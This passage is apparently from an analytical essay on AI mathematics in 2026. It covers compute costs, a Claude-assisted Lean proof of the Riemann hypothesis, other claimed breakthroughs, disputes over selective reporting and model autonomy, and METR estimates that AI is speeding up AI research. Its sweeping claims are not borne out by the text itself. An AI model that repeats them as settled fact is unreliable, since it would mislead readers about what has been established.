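The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. A single effort on the scale of Navier–Stokes would have raised the average to about 350 million tokens, so most of these results can't have come from thousands of agents. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them brings the total to roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per published result.

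The release is the best evidence that the trained model was responsible for most of the ordinary research results. It covers many areas of mathematics, and only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model's advantage extends beyond problems like unit distance. One proof shows that no algorithm can tell, for every equation like *y*² = *x*³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release.

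The most striking result, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, probably needed more computation than the others. The nontrivial zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis they are all on the strip's centre line. Because the zeros are symmetric about this line, the result rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side. OpenAI said that the result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

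### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and checked the proof with Lean's core program and a second, independently written checker, and neither found an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

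Of the year's results, this one had the most expert guidance. Alpöge says he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He had Claude work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it suggested handling a sum of length *X* by chaining together about √*X* copies of a construction called a theta lift, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

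In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when Sumner, who is not a mathematician, offered only encouragement, which suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered in November. But the model and the amount of computation may also have changed in the three and a half months between the two attempts. Giving the November model Sumner's messages and the same amount of computation could separate the effect of Alpöge's guidance from the effects of those changes.

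People don't yet understand the whole proof, which also makes it hard to judge who contributed what. Rubinstein's working guide, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still left thirteen hypotheses without full proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Lean guarantees that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show which idea was most important or who had it.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge had also used Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a function built from polynomials can always be reversed if it never folds or crushes the space around any point. The counterexample can't be reversed because it sends several points to the same place.

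One mathematician had a part in three such results, which suggests that expertise matters a great deal, although he also works at Anthropic and may have had better models and more computation than other people. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to solve a 60-year-old problem, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Expert guidance is therefore not always necessary, though it may be for the hardest problems.

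### Training, selection and autonomy

Critics have objected that companies keep secret how they train their models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked what data OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model was trained on, how its design differed from earlier models and how much each problem had cost. The Decoder reports that OpenAI didn't say. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI partly answered, saying that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train a general agent and a model that came second in a programming contest.

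That is evidence for a general method, but it doesn't show how much mathematics was in the data. The unit-distance result leaves this open too, because a model with no training "specifically for mathematics" may still have been trained on a great many mathematics problems among other things. None of the year's results show whether the cause was the general pipeline itself or a general pipeline with a strong emphasis on mathematics.

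Selective reporting is easier to manage. Alon and colleagues include a comment by Daniel Litt that the best autonomous results have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A company that publishes only the successes makes its model look more reliable than it is. Leech and colleagues note that the October success rate was far below the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier, so these rates probably depend heavily on which problems a company chooses.

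Still, failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct, and 6% of 4,000 open problems is remarkable. The Riemann hypothesis also makes selection a less convincing explanation. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people could once reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

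In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) also questioned how autonomous the unit-distance model was. He quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that mathematicians had identified the counterexample in a long transcript, extracted the important parts and rewritten them as a proof. By Newport's account, people did a substantial part of the work.

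Alon and colleagues describe a smaller human role, limited to the presentation, and Bloom calls the original proof "completely valid". However, outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they could confirm that the proof was right but not exactly how the model reached it. Even if Newport is correct, recognising a proof in a transcript is a much smaller contribution than inventing it.

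Newport also suspected that the model was extremely expensive to run, and predicted that AI mathematics would move to smaller, cheaper models tuned for mathematics, with more powerful scaffolds. So far, though, OpenAI's low-cost results have come from its large general models. Newport's stronger point is that the most impressive results are in mathematics and programming. This fits the view that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is a reason not to expect equal progress in every subject.

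### Why the pace increased

In nine months AI went from proving lemmas to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Scaling alone might explain this, but AI may also have started to speed up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

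At that pace, the time between Claude's failed and successful attempts on the Riemann hypothesis would have produced as much progress as about seven months did earlier. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check the estimate. Anthropic said that month that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

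Google DeepMind gave a different account in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of AI ability had risen steadily, without significant acceleration. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

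Both accounts may be right, because they describe different companies and use different measures. Google DeepMind's position may also have changed. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both explanations are compatible with the general pipeline in mathematics, because more computation scales it up and AI researchers can improve its methods or run more experiments. But if METR is right, a forecast based only on the growth in computation would have underestimated progress by 2026. Someone in 2022 would have had to predict both that larger models would be better at mathematics and that language models would help to improve language models.
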